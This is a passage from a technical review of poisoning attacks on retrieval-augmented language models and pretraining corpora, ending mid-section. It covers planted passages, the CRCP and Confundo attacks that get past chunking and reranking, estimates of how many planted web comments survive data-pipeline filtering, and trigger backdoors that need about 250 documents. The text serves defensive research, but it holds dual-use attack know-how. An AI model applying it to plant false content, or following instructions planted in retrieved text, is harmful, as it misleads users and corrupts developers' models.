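Repetition can also sway a model, though a person would normally discount copies of the same argument. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models groups of web documents on contested yes-or-no questions. When every document opposed a model's initial answer, reworded copies of a single document changed the answer 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 68 per cent for distinct documents. But when the answer did change, it took fewer distinct documents (about 1.4 on average) than reworded copies (2.0).

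Other findings on repetition are mixed. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which repetition could reverse a preference for more credible sources across 13 open models. It also cites a study in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve correctness, while varied documents helped a lot.

Naphade also found that earlier passages had more influence than later ones. This favours an attacker whose passage ranks first, if the software lists passages in order of score. Asking the model which passage mattered most is unreliable. Llama-3.1-70B identified the right one on only 26 per cent of questions, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing among about nine documents.

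### Attacks on questions the attacker hasn't seen

The attacks described so far each target a question chosen in advance. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced attacks on questions the attacker has never seen. They grouped a sample of questions by the similarity of their embeddings and used a copy of the retriever to tune one passage to each group. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for a new question.

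This is harder because one passage has to be close to many questions. Suppose a receipts question has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), so that its cosine with the hotel question is 0.36. The best position for a passage aimed at both is halfway between them, where it scores

√((1 + 0.36) / 2) ≈ 0.82

with each. That is higher than an unrelated chunk would score but lower than the genuine hotel chunk at 0.96. Every further question in a new direction makes the compromise worse. For ten questions at right angles to one another, the best possible score is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Broad attacks therefore need questions that are close together, many passages or a weakness in the retriever.

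In Contriever, a retriever from 2022, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84 per cent of new Natural Questions queries. A single passage almost never reached the top 20 in other retrievers of the time, but when 500 were planted, at least one did so for at least half the questions in every retriever. Fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions with Contriever also put at least one passage in the top 20 for 94 per cent of questions about finance, in a different corpus. These passages did not work on other types of retriever, and none reached the top 20 of a BM25 keyword search.

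*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) links Contriever's weakness to its scoring. Contriever uses the dot product without dividing by the lengths of the vectors, so a passage with an unusually long embedding scores higher on every question. In the example above, a compromise passage with an embedding three times as long would score about 2.47 with both questions and beat every chunk whose embedding has length 1. The attack on a known question does not depend on this flaw. When Zou and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which does divide by the lengths, black-box success stayed between 93 and 100 per cent.

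Li and colleagues repeated the broad attack on newer retrievers with 50 planted passages. Planted passages reached the top 20 results for 89 to 99 per cent of questions with Contriever, 0.3 to 11 per cent with Qwen3 and none with GTE. Linq, another modern retriever, resisted the attack less consistently, with success rates below 1 per cent on MS MARCO but 44 per cent on HotpotQA. Passages tuned for one retriever succeeded on another less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test an attacker who first builds an imitation of the target retriever, an approach that could work much better.

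Narrowing the subject makes the attack easier, as expected from the geometry. *TROPT* (2026) describes an attack that targeted any question about Harry Potter with ten passages in a corpus of 8 million. The passages reached the top results for 72 to 76 per cent of 62 new questions. One of the two embedding models was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are secret. The attack needed only the embeddings that OpenAI's public service returns, so keeping a model's weights private is not enough to prevent it. A rival hotel chain that wanted to influence the answers to every question about hotels would be in a similar position.

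However, appearing in the results meets only the retrieval condition. Zhong and colleagues' passages were mostly gibberish, and when Zou and colleagues tried this method, it produced the chosen false answer for at most 3 per cent of questions. Zhong and colleagues also tested passages that began with a readable conspiracy slogan. Ten of them reached the top 20 for 59.6 per cent of questions. This would expose people using an ordinary search engine to the slogan, but it does not show that a model would repeat it. *UniC-RAG* (2025) tries to meet both conditions for a large, varied set of questions by grouping them, but its attacker chooses those questions in advance.

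### Are the tests too easy for the attacker?

Critics object that the conditions in these experiments favor the attack. The planted passages are short enough to enter the index whole, the attacker often knows the exact question, and the system searches once without a reranker. On a company wiki, chunking might separate the false hotel limit from the words that make it rank high. Employees might ask about "accommodation" instead of "hotels", and a reranker might drop the passage.

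Studies differ on how much rewording a question weakens an attack. Hu and colleagues found that even slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of earlier attacks, a larger loss than Zou and colleagues measured when they reworded their questions. Rewording can also make genuine passages harder to retrieve. When Li and colleagues replaced words in MS MARCO questions with synonyms, the quality of the retrievers' ordinary results fell by 22 to 27 per cent. An employee's unusual phrasing could therefore push the genuine travel policy out of the results as well as the fake one.

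The high success rates in *PoisonedRAG* are best read as what attackers can achieve when their text reaches the index intact and they can predict the question. Hu et al. and Nie et al. later tested existing attacks in more complete pipelines, where many lost much of their effect.

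## Chunking and reranking: which attacks survive the full pipeline

Developers add chunking and reranking to improve answers from legitimate documents, but either step can also keep a planted passage from reaching the model.

### How a chunk boundary splits a planted passage

Suppose the employee adds a paragraph to a long wiki page about business trips. The paragraph opens with the question her colleagues are likely to ask, then gives 400 dollars as the hotel limit. If a chunk boundary separates the question from the limit, the first chunk closely matches a colleague's query but doesn't contain the figure. The next chunk contains the figure but may not mention hotels, so the retriever is unlikely to return it. Neither chunk meets both the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

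The risk of a split depends on the passage's length. If chunks hold W tokens without overlap, and a planted passage of L tokens starts at a random point in a longer document, a boundary cuts it with probability

(L − 1) / W

provided that L is no greater than W. With 128-token chunks, a boundary cuts a 40-token passage about 30 per cent of the time, and a passage longer than 128 tokens never fits in one chunk. Overlap between chunks reduces this risk, just as it does for genuine sentences.

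Nie and colleagues measure the damage with the signal retention rate:

signal retention rate = (similarity of the best chunk to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

Suppose the whole planted page scores 0.90 against the hotel question, and its three chunks score 0.54, 0.45 and 0.20. The rate is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6. If the employee had put the subject and the false limit in one sentence, the chunk containing it might score 0.81, which would raise the rate to 0.9.

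The team calculated the rate for 100 documents. With 128-character chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 for Joint-GCG (a later attack that tunes its text against both the retriever and the language model), and 0.34 for RAG Paradox. Every document from the three attacks fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers in the study reliably kept a chunk. With 512-character chunks, the medians were about 0.39 higher.

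These chunks are much shorter than those in many products. A chunk of 128 characters holds about 20 words and one of 512 characters about 85, while the defaults at AWS and OpenAI are about 300 and 800 tokens. Chunk boundaries would split fewer planted paragraphs at those larger sizes. The retention rate also doesn't account for competition from other documents. A fragment that keeps 60 per cent of its page's score can still rank first on a wiki where little else mentions hotels.

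### Why a reranker can reject a top search result

Starting a passage with the question raises the passage's score in an embedding search, whatever the rest contains. A cross-encoder compares the question and the passage directly, so it can detect that the repeated question doesn't fit the surrounding text and doesn't answer anything. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason rerankers suppress planted text. Passages that an attacker has tuned to one embedding model are at a further disadvantage because the tuning can garble them.

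### CRCP, an attack designed for chunks and rerankers

In June 2026 Nie and colleagues proposed an attack called Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP). It plants text designed to score well with both the search and the reranker, stay close to the question throughout, and keep its score when chunk boundaries move. The attacker doesn't know the target's chunk size and prepares the text with public models similar to the target's.

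The team compared CRCP with the three earlier attacks in a system with retrieval alone and in one with chunking and reranking. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Retrieval alone | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20 | 13.25 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.17 | 15.13 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33 | 32.16 |
| CRCP | 92.81 | 92.19 |

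The pattern was similar across six language models and three question sets. In the full pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 12 to 17 per cent of questions and CRCP on 89 to 96 per cent. CRCP's success rate also stayed above 65 per cent against four dedicated defences.

As in PoisonedRAG's original tests, an attack can count as successful even if the response also contains the correct answer. With retrieval alone, 88.2 per cent of GPT-4o's responses contained PoisonedRAG's false answer and 32.6 per cent contained the correct one, so at least a fifth contained both.

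**Chunk size.** CRCP succeeded less often with small chunks. Its success rate was about 80 to 86 per cent with 128-character chunks and 88 to 94 per cent with 512-character chunks, across three retrievers, two rerankers and all six models. These figures are for early chunking, in which the pipeline splits a document before embedding each chunk separately.

**Late chunking.** In late chunking, the embedding model processes the whole document first and produces a vector for every token. The pipeline then splits the document and averages the vectors within each chunk:

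e(c) = (1/|c|) × Σ hₜ, summed over the tokens t in chunk c

Here |c| is the number of tokens in the chunk and hₜ is the vector for token t. In early chunking, hₜ reflects only the words in the same chunk, while in late chunking it reflects the whole document. If the word "hotel" is in one chunk and "150 dollars" in the next, late chunking gives the second chunk an embedding that still reflects the subject of hotels. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) notes that the technique requires no extra training. It does require an embedding model that accepts long inputs, such as the one in *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) that processes up to 8,192 tokens.

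Late chunking reduced CRCP's success rate to about 70 to 77 per cent with 128-character chunks but made little difference with 512-character ones. Nie and colleagues attribute the reduction to dilution, in which a planted passage's embedding takes on some of the surrounding page's subject. They tested late chunking only against CRCP, so its effect on other attacks is unknown. It might help a planted passage split by a chunk boundary, since the fragment with the false figure would have an embedding closer to the question, but the model would still receive only that fragment's text.

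The team removed each of the four aims from the attack in turn to find out which mattered. This ablation also used Natural Questions and GPT-4o.

| Version of CRCP | Success rate (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2 | |
| Without the boundary term | 61.3 | 31 |
| Without the reranker term | 55.8 | 36 |
| Without the coherence term | 43.4 | 49 |
| Search term only | 14.2 | 78 |

In the paper's table, removing the coherence term caused a larger loss than removing any other single term. But the text describes the reranker term as the most important, and gives losses of only 19 points for coherence and 11 for boundaries. Another result is also hard to reconcile with the table, because reducing the reranker term to a quarter of its usual weight cut the success rate to 45.3 per cent, which is lower than the rate after removing it altogether. The name "coherence" is also misleading,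 because the formula measures how close the words in a chunk are to the question.

The study is some evidence that tuning for the search alone is not enough, since that version of CRCP did about as badly as PoisonedRAG. It is only weak evidence about which of these three terms matters most.

### Confundo, an attack on an unknown pipeline

Hu and colleagues had addressed the same weaknesses in February 2026 with their attack, Confundo. They trained a small language model to write planted texts and rewarded it when a text ranked high in the search, produced the intended answer and read fluently. They also rewarded it for texts that still worked when the question was reworded or the text was split in two.

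In the main test, the target system split documents into 128-token chunks and gave Llama 3 8B the three highest-ranked chunks. On questions about Harry Potter, with one planted text per question, Confundo succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for AuthChain, the best earlier attack.

Length probably explains part of this gap. Confundo's texts averaged 31 words and AuthChain's 115. At the study's ratio of about 1.25 tokens per word, an average AuthChain text has about 143 tokens and can't fit in one chunk. A chunk boundary would cut an average Confundo text less than a third of the time.

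Hu and colleagues then varied the target system:

- **Paraphrased questions.** Confundo's success rate fell only from 88 to 81 per cent, a much smaller loss than that of earlier attacks.
- **Unknown retrievers.** Confundo's texts reached the results almost every time, even in three search systems that the team had not used in training. One of these was a BM25 keyword search.
- **Unknown chunk sizes.** Confundo did best at every size tested. Its success rate declined slightly as chunks grew, because a short text makes up less of a large chunk.
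- **Unknown language models.** Success rates ranged from 86 to 92 per cent, including against Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **Reranking.** Confundo succeeded on 78 per cent of questions and AuthChain on 55 per cent.

When the researchers left out the training for realistic pipelines, the retriever still returned the planted text for 91 per cent of questions, but the attack's success rate fell to 59 per cent, perhaps because the retriever often returned a fragment without the false answer. The attack also works better on questions that the generator has trained on. For news questions, it succeeded on 83 per cent of those used in training and 74 per cent of those the generator had not seen.

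### Do rerankers stop poisoning?

The two studies seem to disagree about reranking. Nie and colleagues present it as a main reason earlier attacks fail, while Hu and colleagues report that it had limited impact. Confundo lost 10 points when a reranker was added, while AuthChain's result hardly changed.

The reranker in the CRCP study keeps only the best-scoring chunks, so a low score can remove a planted passage altogether. Hu and colleagues describe a reranker that reorders the retrieved passages, but they don't mention dropping any. If the model receives three passages with or without reranking, moving the false one from first place to third leaves it in the prompt.

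The main comparison in the CRCP study adds chunking and reranking at the same time, so PoisonedRAG's fall from 88.2 to 13.25 per cent can't be credited to the reranker alone. Chunking may already have broken up many of the planted passages.

Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they added a reranker and left the chunking unchanged. The retriever found 100 candidates for each question, and the reranker kept five. The team planted five passages per question, used 500 questions from each dataset and tried two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA. The table shows percentage success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B.

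| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Claim that the correct answer is outdated | 85.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 72.6 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| False claim alone | 37.0 | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| Text written with rerankers in mind | 91.8 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| The same, tuned on a copy of the reranker | 82.2 | 72.2 | 71.0 |

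A reranker that discards passages can therefore more than halve PoisonedRAG's success rate without chunking. It did much less against plain false claims, which have no added text to improve their search ranking. The last two rows show the team's own attack, which aims to make the planted text look like a direct and well-supported answer. In the tuned version, a single planted passage still succeeded on 58.6 per cent of questions. The attack was weaker on MS MARCO, where the two versions succeeded on 41 and 53 per cent of questions with MiniLM.

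A standard reranker may give less protection than this, because Yang and colleagues first trained each reranker on 1,000 harmless examples from the same dataset. They also added the user's question to every candidate before reranking, which removed the advantage of planted texts that repeat the question.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, found a smaller effect. Reranking with a version of MiniLM reduced the success rate of a fluent attack from 57.5 to 46.8 per cent, with one planted document per question. Larger rerankers kept more of the planted documents out of the top ten results. When Qian adapted the attack to the MiniLM reranker, the success rate rose to 51.2 per cent.

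*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the only study that directly compares the effects of reordering results and discarding them. It covers product search, where a seller plants text to get a product recommended. In one experiment, the researchers gave a language model the same ten products in the original order, in the reranker's order, and in the reranker's order with only the top five kept. Reordering raised the average success rate of seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points. Dropping the bottom five then lowered it by 4.6 points, so the attacks still succeeded more often than with no reranker.

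This reranker was a language model, Qwen3-8B, so it may have followed some of the instructions planted in many of the attacks and moved the seller's product up the list. MiniLM and ELECTRA only produce a relevance score and can't follow instructions, which may be why direct instructions did so badly in Yang and colleagues' test. An operator worried about indirect prompt injection therefore has a reason to prefer a small cross-encoder to a general-purpose language model for reranking.

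Yin and colleagues also tested the complete system, where the planted text could affect whether the retriever found the product. Attacks that tuned individual words succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. A fixed instruction to override the task succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time, partly because the added text made the product harder to retrieve. Three attacks that used a language model to refine their wording still succeeded 40 to 54 per cent of the time.

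### What ordinary processing lets through

Chunking and reranking are most effective against long passages, garbled text and passages that rely on repeating the question. An attacker can avoid all three by writing a short, fluent statement that answers the question on its own, as a good genuine passage does. For example, "The hotel limit is now 400 dollars a night" fits in almost any chunk. Neither step checks whether the figure is correct, so a reranker has no basis for ranking the statement below the real policy.

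An attacker can write such a statement without inside knowledge of the pipeline. Confundo's attacker had none, and the simpler version of Yang and colleagues' attack used neither the retriever nor the reranker. The low success rates of older attacks in full pipelines are therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who expects chunking and reranking. None of these studies tested the newest language models, which may handle conflicting passages better. But a better model would not change which passages reach it, because chunking and reranking happen first.

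A reranker also needs enough good genuine passages to rank above the planted ones. When Yang and colleagues reduced the number of candidates from 100 to 40, the success rate of their simpler attack rose from 63.0 to 76.4 per cent, because fewer genuine passages were competing with the planted ones. A company wiki may have too few passages about hotel spending to push the false limit out of the reranker's top five.

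## How much planted web text reaches a training corpus

An employee who plants a false hotel limit on the company wiki can find out the same day whether the assistant repeats it, but someone who plants text for a training corpus gets no such feedback. The text reaches the corpus only if a crawler fetches the page while the text is on it, an extractor keeps the text, and the page passes filters that discard most of the web. Earlier studies of training-data poisoning mostly left these steps out. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text remains after each step.

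### A comment's route into Dolma 3

Suppose a hotel chain wants future models to recommend it and posts praise for its rooms under thousands of travel articles. HalfLife estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus as

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Graf and colleagues estimated these factors using pages from Common Crawl and the published recipe for Dolma 3. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 sampled pages. When they simulated adding a comment, the extractor kept the added text in 71.9 per cent of cases. Of those pages, 5.5 per cent passed filtering (rule-based checks, deduplication and quality scoring).

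| Step | Share that passes | Left from a million pages |
|---|---|---|
| Comments detected | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| First filter | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Second filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Third filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13 per cent.

The filters judge a page as a whole, so a comment mostly passes or fails with the article above it. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for quality. Survival did not rise significantly when GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds with feedback on earlier attempts. Genuine comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the simulated ones.

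Deduplication may help the attacker. A new comment makes a page differ from its earlier captures, so exact matching no longer treats it as a copy. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* keeps the most recent of a set of near-copies, which would be the one with the comment. But if an attacker pasted the same long message on many pages, substring matching would remove most of the copies.

In 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. If 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get that many documents into the corpus. The HalfLife paper's introduction gives the rate as 0.15 per cent, which would lower the total to about 167,000, but this difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

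The introduction also compares HalfLife's rate with Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of Dolma 3, to suggest that comment sections are a larger opening for attackers than Wikipedia, which earlier attacks targeted. The Wikipedia figure is a share of documents, 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion in the pool from which the Olmo team drew its training mix. The HalfLife figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

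Comparing document counts is more informative. The crawl that Graf and colleagues sampled holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). Commenting on every page where they detected comments would take about 73 million posts, of which about 2.9 million would get through. That is less than half of Wikipedia's document count, but it comes from a single crawl, and Dolma 3 draws on 104. The opportunity is therefore large, although no attacker is likely to use more than a small fraction of it.

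### Where the estimate could be wrong

The estimate of 190,000 attempts assumes that the attacker picks pages at random, including the 97 per cent without detected comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300, published comments. That is much less reassuring, though the attacker would have to submit more than 6,300 if the sites rejected some.

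Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones, so HalfLife does not measure how many planted comments live sites would publish. The test sites ran WordPress, the publishing software behind 85 per cent of the pages with comments that they found. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments, and all three automated posting methods worked. According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the software on a live site tests each new comment and holds any that fails for the site's administrator to approve or delete. Administrators can also choose to approve every comment by hand. If one in ten planted comments appeared, an attacker would have to submit about 63,000 to get 6,300 published.

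Many sites also require an account to post. In 100 of the crawl's 100,000 archive files, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with a comment platform, of which 84,429 accepted posts without an account. Those files should hold about 2.16 million pages, so roughly 17 per cent had a comment platform and 3.9 per cent accepted posts without an account. The main estimate's 3.4 per cent is close to the lower figure, so it is plausible for anonymous posting but too low for an attacker who is willing to register.

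A published comment also has to stay up until a crawler returns, so the attempt fails if a moderator deletes it first. About 64 per cent of the addresses in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl had appeared in an earlier one, but that share doesn't give the chance that the crawler will revisit any particular page.

A page that enters the pool may still be left out of training. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in Dolma 3's pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix. Multiplying HalfLife's result by this share would probably count some losses twice, because both reflect quality filtering. It would also ignore the repetition of high-scoring pages.

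The largest uncertainty is how well Dolma 3 represents other pipelines, most of which are undisclosed. Even the public ones differ from the start. Dolma 3 extracts text with Resiliparse, while FineWeb uses Trafilatura. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of such tools, found that Resiliparse let through 22.8 per cent of the boilerplate it tested for, compared with 6.6 per cent for Trafilatura. A stricter extractor may still keep comments, however. Trafilatura includes them by default, according to its documentation.

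### Advertisements and other text that crawlers miss

Graf and colleagues found that text in purchased advertisements almost never reaches Common Crawl's archive, although an advertising network can place it on thousands of respectable websites without asking each site's owner. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that fetch advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

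Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 76 per cent of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two thirds was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray program code. These results don't cover sponsored articles, which are part of the page's own text and need the site owner's approval.

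A propaganda operation appears to have failed for the same reason. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media through websites posing as independent outlets. Many of the sites load their articles with scripts, and the investigators found no article text in the copies they checked in Common Crawl. Common Crawl did capture the full text of press releases on the same sites, which did not depend on scripts.

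### When the whole page is planted

A planted comment can pass quality filters because of the page around it, but a page written entirely by an attacker has to pass on its own text. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such pages survive filtering, using output from the error generator Poison Fountain and from Nepenthes, a tarpit that strings words together by their frequency. They reproduced the pipelines behind three public corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and also ran ordinary crawled pages through them for comparison. The table gives the percentage of pages that survived.

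| Pages | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Ordinary pages, all languages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary pages in English | 33.2 | 46.8 | not given |

The same Poison Fountain text had a one in two chance of getting through the C4 pipeline and a one in a thousand chance of getting through DCLM-baseline's. HalfLife's estimate is based on one pipeline, so it could be far off for another.

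The filters removed this text mainly for its format, not for being wrong. One rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, caused 97 per cent of the removals. Most Poison Fountain text imitates software documentation, and real documentation survived FineWeb even less often, at a rate of 0.3 per cent. Page format also mattered for tarpits. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one that had done well in FineWeb's pipeline and changed one property of its pages at a time. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut its survival rate from 91.9 to 16.4 per cent, although it made the text no less coherent.

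Classifiers trained to recognise quality were no better at filtering out planted text. The one used for DCLM-baseline accepted 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain text and 11.2 per cent of real English pages. It accepted the Nepenthes word strings about as often as real pages.

Code passed through filtering most easily. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain code, close to the 95.0 per cent it kept of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Yet about two thirds of the Poison Fountain code that the researchers checked by hand had a defect, such as reversed logic. Somebody would first have to upload the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 isn't trained on crawled web pages.

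Poison Fountain is not known to have changed any model, so the team also tested training data from three published attacks that had worked. Every pipeline and filter kept the poisoned versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts.

One real case allows a check of the survival rates. A reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0 per cent of the stored Nepenthes pages. A 2025 crawl had captured 34 pages of the maze, so about one should have reached the released dataset, and the researchers found one tarpit page there. A single page can't confirm the rate, but the match shows that a reproduced pipeline can give a realistic estimate.

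State-backed publishers produce far more text. DFRLab reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab argues that this will almost certainly skew future models. The archive count alone doesn't support such a strong claim, because developers filter the archived pages and the model DFRLab examined was too old to have learned from most of them.

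For older material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in the covert Doppelgänger campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A successful completion is good evidence that some copy of the article was in the training data, possibly from another site, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the article was excluded, because a model can be trained on a text without memorising it.

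Training corpora contain a lot of text that governments publish openly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb collections. These articles made up as much as 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur. Much of this is not poisoning, because a state broadcaster that publishes under its own name for its usual audience is not hiding who wrote the text. But the Uyghur figure suggests that an attacker would need little text to become a major source in a language with a small web, a risk that Graf and colleagues also raise.

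### What rewriting removes

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this rewriting. They added four kinds of poison to pages that had passed all the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survived |
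|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful content survived in 70 per cent of documents, but without its trigger it could no longer teach the model to produce that content only when the trigger appears. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against backdoors that depend on an exact string. It does much less against plain claims, which shifted the preferences of small models that the team trained on them. Because a good paraphrase preserves a page's claims, a better rewriting model may preserve more of the planted ones. Rewriting offers no protection if the developer also trains on the original pages.

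### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline but tested none of them. One is for extractors to remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Software for this partly exists. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a documented setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and another for skipping chosen parts of a page. The drawback is that user posts are often worth keeping, like the forum explanations that the Olmo team used as examples of good text.

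Another proposal is to use provenance, by flagging pages with open comment forms or giving them less weight in training. If such pages are only about 4 per cent of the web, a developer could do without some of them. But this would also penalise good articles whose comment forms nobody had abused.

The remaining proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added user text as riskier. This would flag the hotel chain's praise on an old travel article, but it would also flag every honest comment posted since the last crawl. It cannot work without an earlier snapshot, which 36 per cent of addresses in the December 2025 crawl lacked. It would also have to run before deduplication discards the older copies.

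Website owners can reduce planted comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive messages. Many of the sites run WordPress, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web at once.

At least one developer filters by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, describes steps to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data. Its developers knew of no earlier model for which this had been done. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest filtering by the addresses that anti-AI activists disclose online. Blocking known sources works even when the text is fluent, but it would miss a planted comment on a reputable travel site.

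## What poisoned training text does to a model

Researchers disagree about whether the effect of planted text on a model depends on its share of the training corpus or on the number of poisoned documents. The answer matters because corpora keep growing. The final mix for Olmo 3 has 5.93 trillion tokens, so a share of 0.1 per cent, a common level in early experiments, would be 5.9 billion tokens. Few attackers could get that much past the filters. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus gives no more protection than a larger retrieval index does.

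### Share or number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and additional models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus and trained three models for each combination of settings.

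Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens (420,000 of 260 billion) and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. The attack worked no better on the smallest model, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times as large.

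The result has two limits. The team tested only three amounts of poison, so they would have missed a rise in the number of poisoned examples needed from just over 100 to just under 250. Model size also grew with the corpus. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution, so a small model trained on a very large corpus might need more poison. The runs with half and double the usual text varied only the corpus size, but over just a fourfold range.

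Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, allowed a wider test. Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger. Its success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. The team fitted a formula to these results:

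success rate = (2/n)^(c^β)

Here n is the number of examples, β is the number of poisoned ones, and c is a constant of about 0.9. Solving for the β that gives 80 per cent success yields

β = ln(ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8)) / ln(1/c)

When n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the required β rises by only 17 per cent. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, but "near-constant" fairly describes the range they tested.

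The constant depends on how training is set up. When the team cut GPT-3.5's learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the German backdoor took about 4,100 poisoned samples when they filled four whole training batches, but fewer when they were scattered thinly among clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates that include poison. An attacker who plants text across the web would get that scattering without extra effort.

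It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens, because every run drew its poisoned documents from the same range of lengths, with an average of 1,680 tokens. The test comments that Graf and colleagues used to estimate the chance of reaching a corpus averaged 37.5 words, or about 47 tokens. If success depends on tokens, an attacker would need about 9,000 such comments in the corpus instead of 250. At a 0.13 per cent chance of inclusion, that would take almost 7 million attempts instead of 190,000.

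### Planted preferences

A hotel chain that wants future models to recommend its rooms needs to change the answer for everyone who asks, so it has no use for a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of poison with short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed 40 handwritten examples for one pair of brands, repeated as needed, into web text from Dolma 3. They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the mix, using about 40 tokens per parameter.

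They then took 20 new questions about the same brands and compared the probability the model assigned to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A score of 50 per cent means no preference. The 1.3-billion-parameter base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, scored 52.5 per cent without poison and 71.5 per cent when 0.1 per cent of its training text was poisoned.

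The table gives the rise in percentage points over a clean model of the same size. The last column shows the rise that remained after instruction tuning on clean example conversations.

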